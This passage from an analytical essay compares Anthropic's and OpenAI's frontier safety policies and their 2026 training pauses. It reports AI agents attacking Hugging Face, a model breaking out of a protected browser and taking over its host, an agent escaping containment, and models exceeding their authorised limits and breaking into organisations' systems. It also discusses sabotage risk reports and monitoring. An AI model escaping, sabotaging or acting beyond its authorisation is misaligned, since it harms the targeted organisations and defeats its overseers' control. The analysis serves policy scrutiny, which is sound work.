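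The July version is stricter about the weapon but allows more help before the threshold is crossed. A model that gave a team significant help with an extremely destructive weapon, but couldn't replace a leading specialist, would have crossed the February threshold but not the July one. Anthropic may have good reason to think that scarce expertise is the real obstacle, but anyone comparing two of its assessments still has to check which wording applied to each.

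### Deciding when the evidence is weak

Anthropic faced a difficult judgement just before it introduced version 3.0 of its policy. The earlier version had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to explain what the model might do if it had goals of its own and how the company had reduced that risk, because it might depend on the model to build and test later ones.

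On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

This was a sensible way to handle doubt, because Anthropic lost little by writing the report if Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, and had at least done something close to what the policy required if the model was above it. But the policy also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, and its own staff made a subjective judgement about whether it had met that burden.

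Two weeks later, the new policy dropped this threshold. A similar requirement still applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The threshold for automated research is now much higher. In the July version, Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most about five times the cost.

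They also cross it if AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic explains that this means two years' progress in one, which is a bigger change than doubling its researchers' productivity. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. People are more likely to agree that such a large change has happened, but by then they will have less time to respond.

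Anthropic's later risk ratings depend just as much on judgement. It rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic commits to assessing each threat separately in its risk reports and estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards. A model with a low rating for residual risk could still be dangerous if somebody stole it and removed those safeguards, and a low rating for sabotage does not measure the risk from weapons. The ratings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can be compared only if they cover the same threat and rest on the same assumptions.

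One reader might take a rating of "low" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another one in a million. The FAA avoids this by attaching a number to each of its categories. Anthropic has nothing like the data behind those numbers, and a made-up figure would be worse than a word. But Anthropic could still make a rating easier to test by describing the result that would have led to a higher one.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether to go ahead. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an independent researcher would need. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers with the trust's approval, and the reviewers can publish their disagreements.

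In February, Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require outside review, though it was running trials. So for most models, the people who approve the assessment also run the company that wants to release it. The researchers who tested their own image defences had a similar conflict of interest, but with much less money at stake.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document" and replaced it in April 2025. The second version has two main levels of danger. A model with High capability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open a new route to such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

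Under a clause in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the other company had done this. It would also have to announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other company, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the same conditions more briefly. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

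The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than its competitor is weaker than it seems. If the competitor's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99 per cent, OpenAI could fall to 51 per cent and still meet it. That leaves the condition about overall risk to prevent such a drop, and it might not, because OpenAI could argue that anyone it refused would use the other model. That argument works only if the other model is as capable and as easy to get. If OpenAI did lower its safeguards, a third company with a similar clause could cite that to justify lowering its own.

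Of these changes, this one most clearly fits competition as an explanation, because it depends entirely on what competitors do. So far, it is better evidence that OpenAI wanted this option than that OpenAI uses it. When OpenAI found in 2026 that it had a model with dangerous hacking abilities, neither of its main announcements about its safeguards relied on the clause.

The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks. The first version had rated a model Critical if its persuasion was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest. The new version covered only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and moved it to the company's rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

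In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this excuses OpenAI. The announcement gave no new measurement showing that persuasion had become less dangerous, so new evidence doesn't explain the change. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Competition is therefore a plausible explanation, though the timing alone can't establish it.

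### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI acted more strictly in the summer of 2026 than that history might suggest. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The company had only recently discovered that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

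OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) also reported the two-week pause, and linked the new monitoring to OpenAI's failure to notice the attack for a week.

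OpenAI raised several of its requirements before it resumed:

- It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses that it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack, could use tools.
- For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, for any purpose.
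- It separated risky work from the internet in such a way that one breach should not be enough to get out.
- It required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, building on research and tests already under way.

These changes took enough computing power and time to suggest that OpenAI wanted to do more than appear careful. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored, and some projects had to wait until engineers had moved them to the more secure systems.

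According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company, working with experts, had seen the model break out of a well-protected browser and take control of the computer running it.

OpenAI also published evidence that Astra behaved better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The company set up fake targets and gave both models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none. In another test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

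The improvement is large, but OpenAI ran these tests itself and based the first one on an incident its staff had just studied. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials. If there were 100, a model that attacked the targets 3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of them. In the second test, about one request in 12 got past the model, so OpenAI was relying on its other safeguards to stop those. OpenAI gave no pass mark for either test, so an outsider can't tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

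OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. By its own assessment, the company had met a higher standard less than a month after delaying the model.

### The standard was the problem

The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and OpenAI had not given that rating to the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI could therefore have followed this rule fully and the attack could still have happened.

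The framework was at best incomplete, because its rules for development did not cover models that could already cause trouble during development. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed to go beyond the current framework.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said that Astra might have reached that level, it still described a broader revision as future work. It had strengthened its safeguards before revising the framework that was supposed to specify them. This is better than the reverse, but it meant that OpenAI was deciding what would be sufficient while it had an expensive model waiting.

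New evidence is a better explanation for the August pause than either of the other two. OpenAI had an attack to explain and test results that it hadn't expected so soon, and it paused even though competition gave it a reason to continue. It had also begun to reverse a drift in its own practice. Staff had noticed agents misbehaving in May and June and let the tests continue, which looks much like normalisation of deviance, although the people responsible hadn't understood what they were seeing.

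### Stopping again

OpenAI's second pause was broader. After the agent escaped on 20 September, the company stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models in settings where the models could use tools. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition is weaker than a list of tests with pass marks, because OpenAI alone decides when it is confident.

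Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within such limits. OpenAI shelved the new model even though it could have argued that the model was still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that its monitors would catch the failures. This is strong evidence that a failed alignment test can stop a product when the company takes the result seriously.

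Anthropic also stopped some work after its models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. By the end of August, it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had already dropped its general promise to pause, so these decisions support its claim that it would still stop when it thought this necessary.

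In September OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for applying safety cases to training as well as release. The incident on 20 September shows why this could help, because it disproved a specific claim in the safety case for that run. If there had only been a general promise to train models safely, staff could have argued that the incident didn't break it, since nobody was hurt and the agent had only asked a chatbot a question.

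A safety case would help more if it also specified who must stop the run when a claim fails, since staff were unsure about this in September. An outside reviewer could check before the run that someone has the authority to stop it, and afterwards that they did so if a claim failed.

These pauses also provide some evidence about Anthropic's argument that a company can't stop alone without falling too far behind its competitors. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and still released Astra at the start of September, so a short pause to complete a clear engineering task seems manageable. Anthropic was worried about a company that has no idea how to meet the requirement while its competitors keep going for months or years. Neither company has yet shown what it would do in that situation.
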